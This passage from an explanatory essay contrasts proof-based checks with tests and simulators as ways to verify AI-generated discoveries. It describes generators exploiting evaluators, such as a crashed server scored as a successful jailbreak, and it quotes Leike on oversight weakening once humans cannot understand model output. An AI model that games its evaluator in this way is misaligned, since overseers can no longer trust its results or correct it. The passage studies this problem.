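When the check is a proof, its reliability doesn't depend on how capable the generator was. If a much more capable system proposed harder discoveries like the Jacobian counterexample, the same kind of check would still reject every false one.

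Tests and simulators don't offer this protection. A more capable generator may find better exploits as well as better candidates, and researchers can only report the exploits they notice. Georgiev and colleagues knew the proven limit in their overlap problem, and Kramár and colleagues could see that a crashed server wasn't a successful jailbreak. Both teams understood their subject well enough to recognize the exploit and repair the evaluator.

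That experience is weak evidence about a system that understands the subject much better than its overseers do. Leike describes today's alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on "an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Separate measures like the jailbreak test could still reveal that something was wrong, but the researchers might not be able to work out what.
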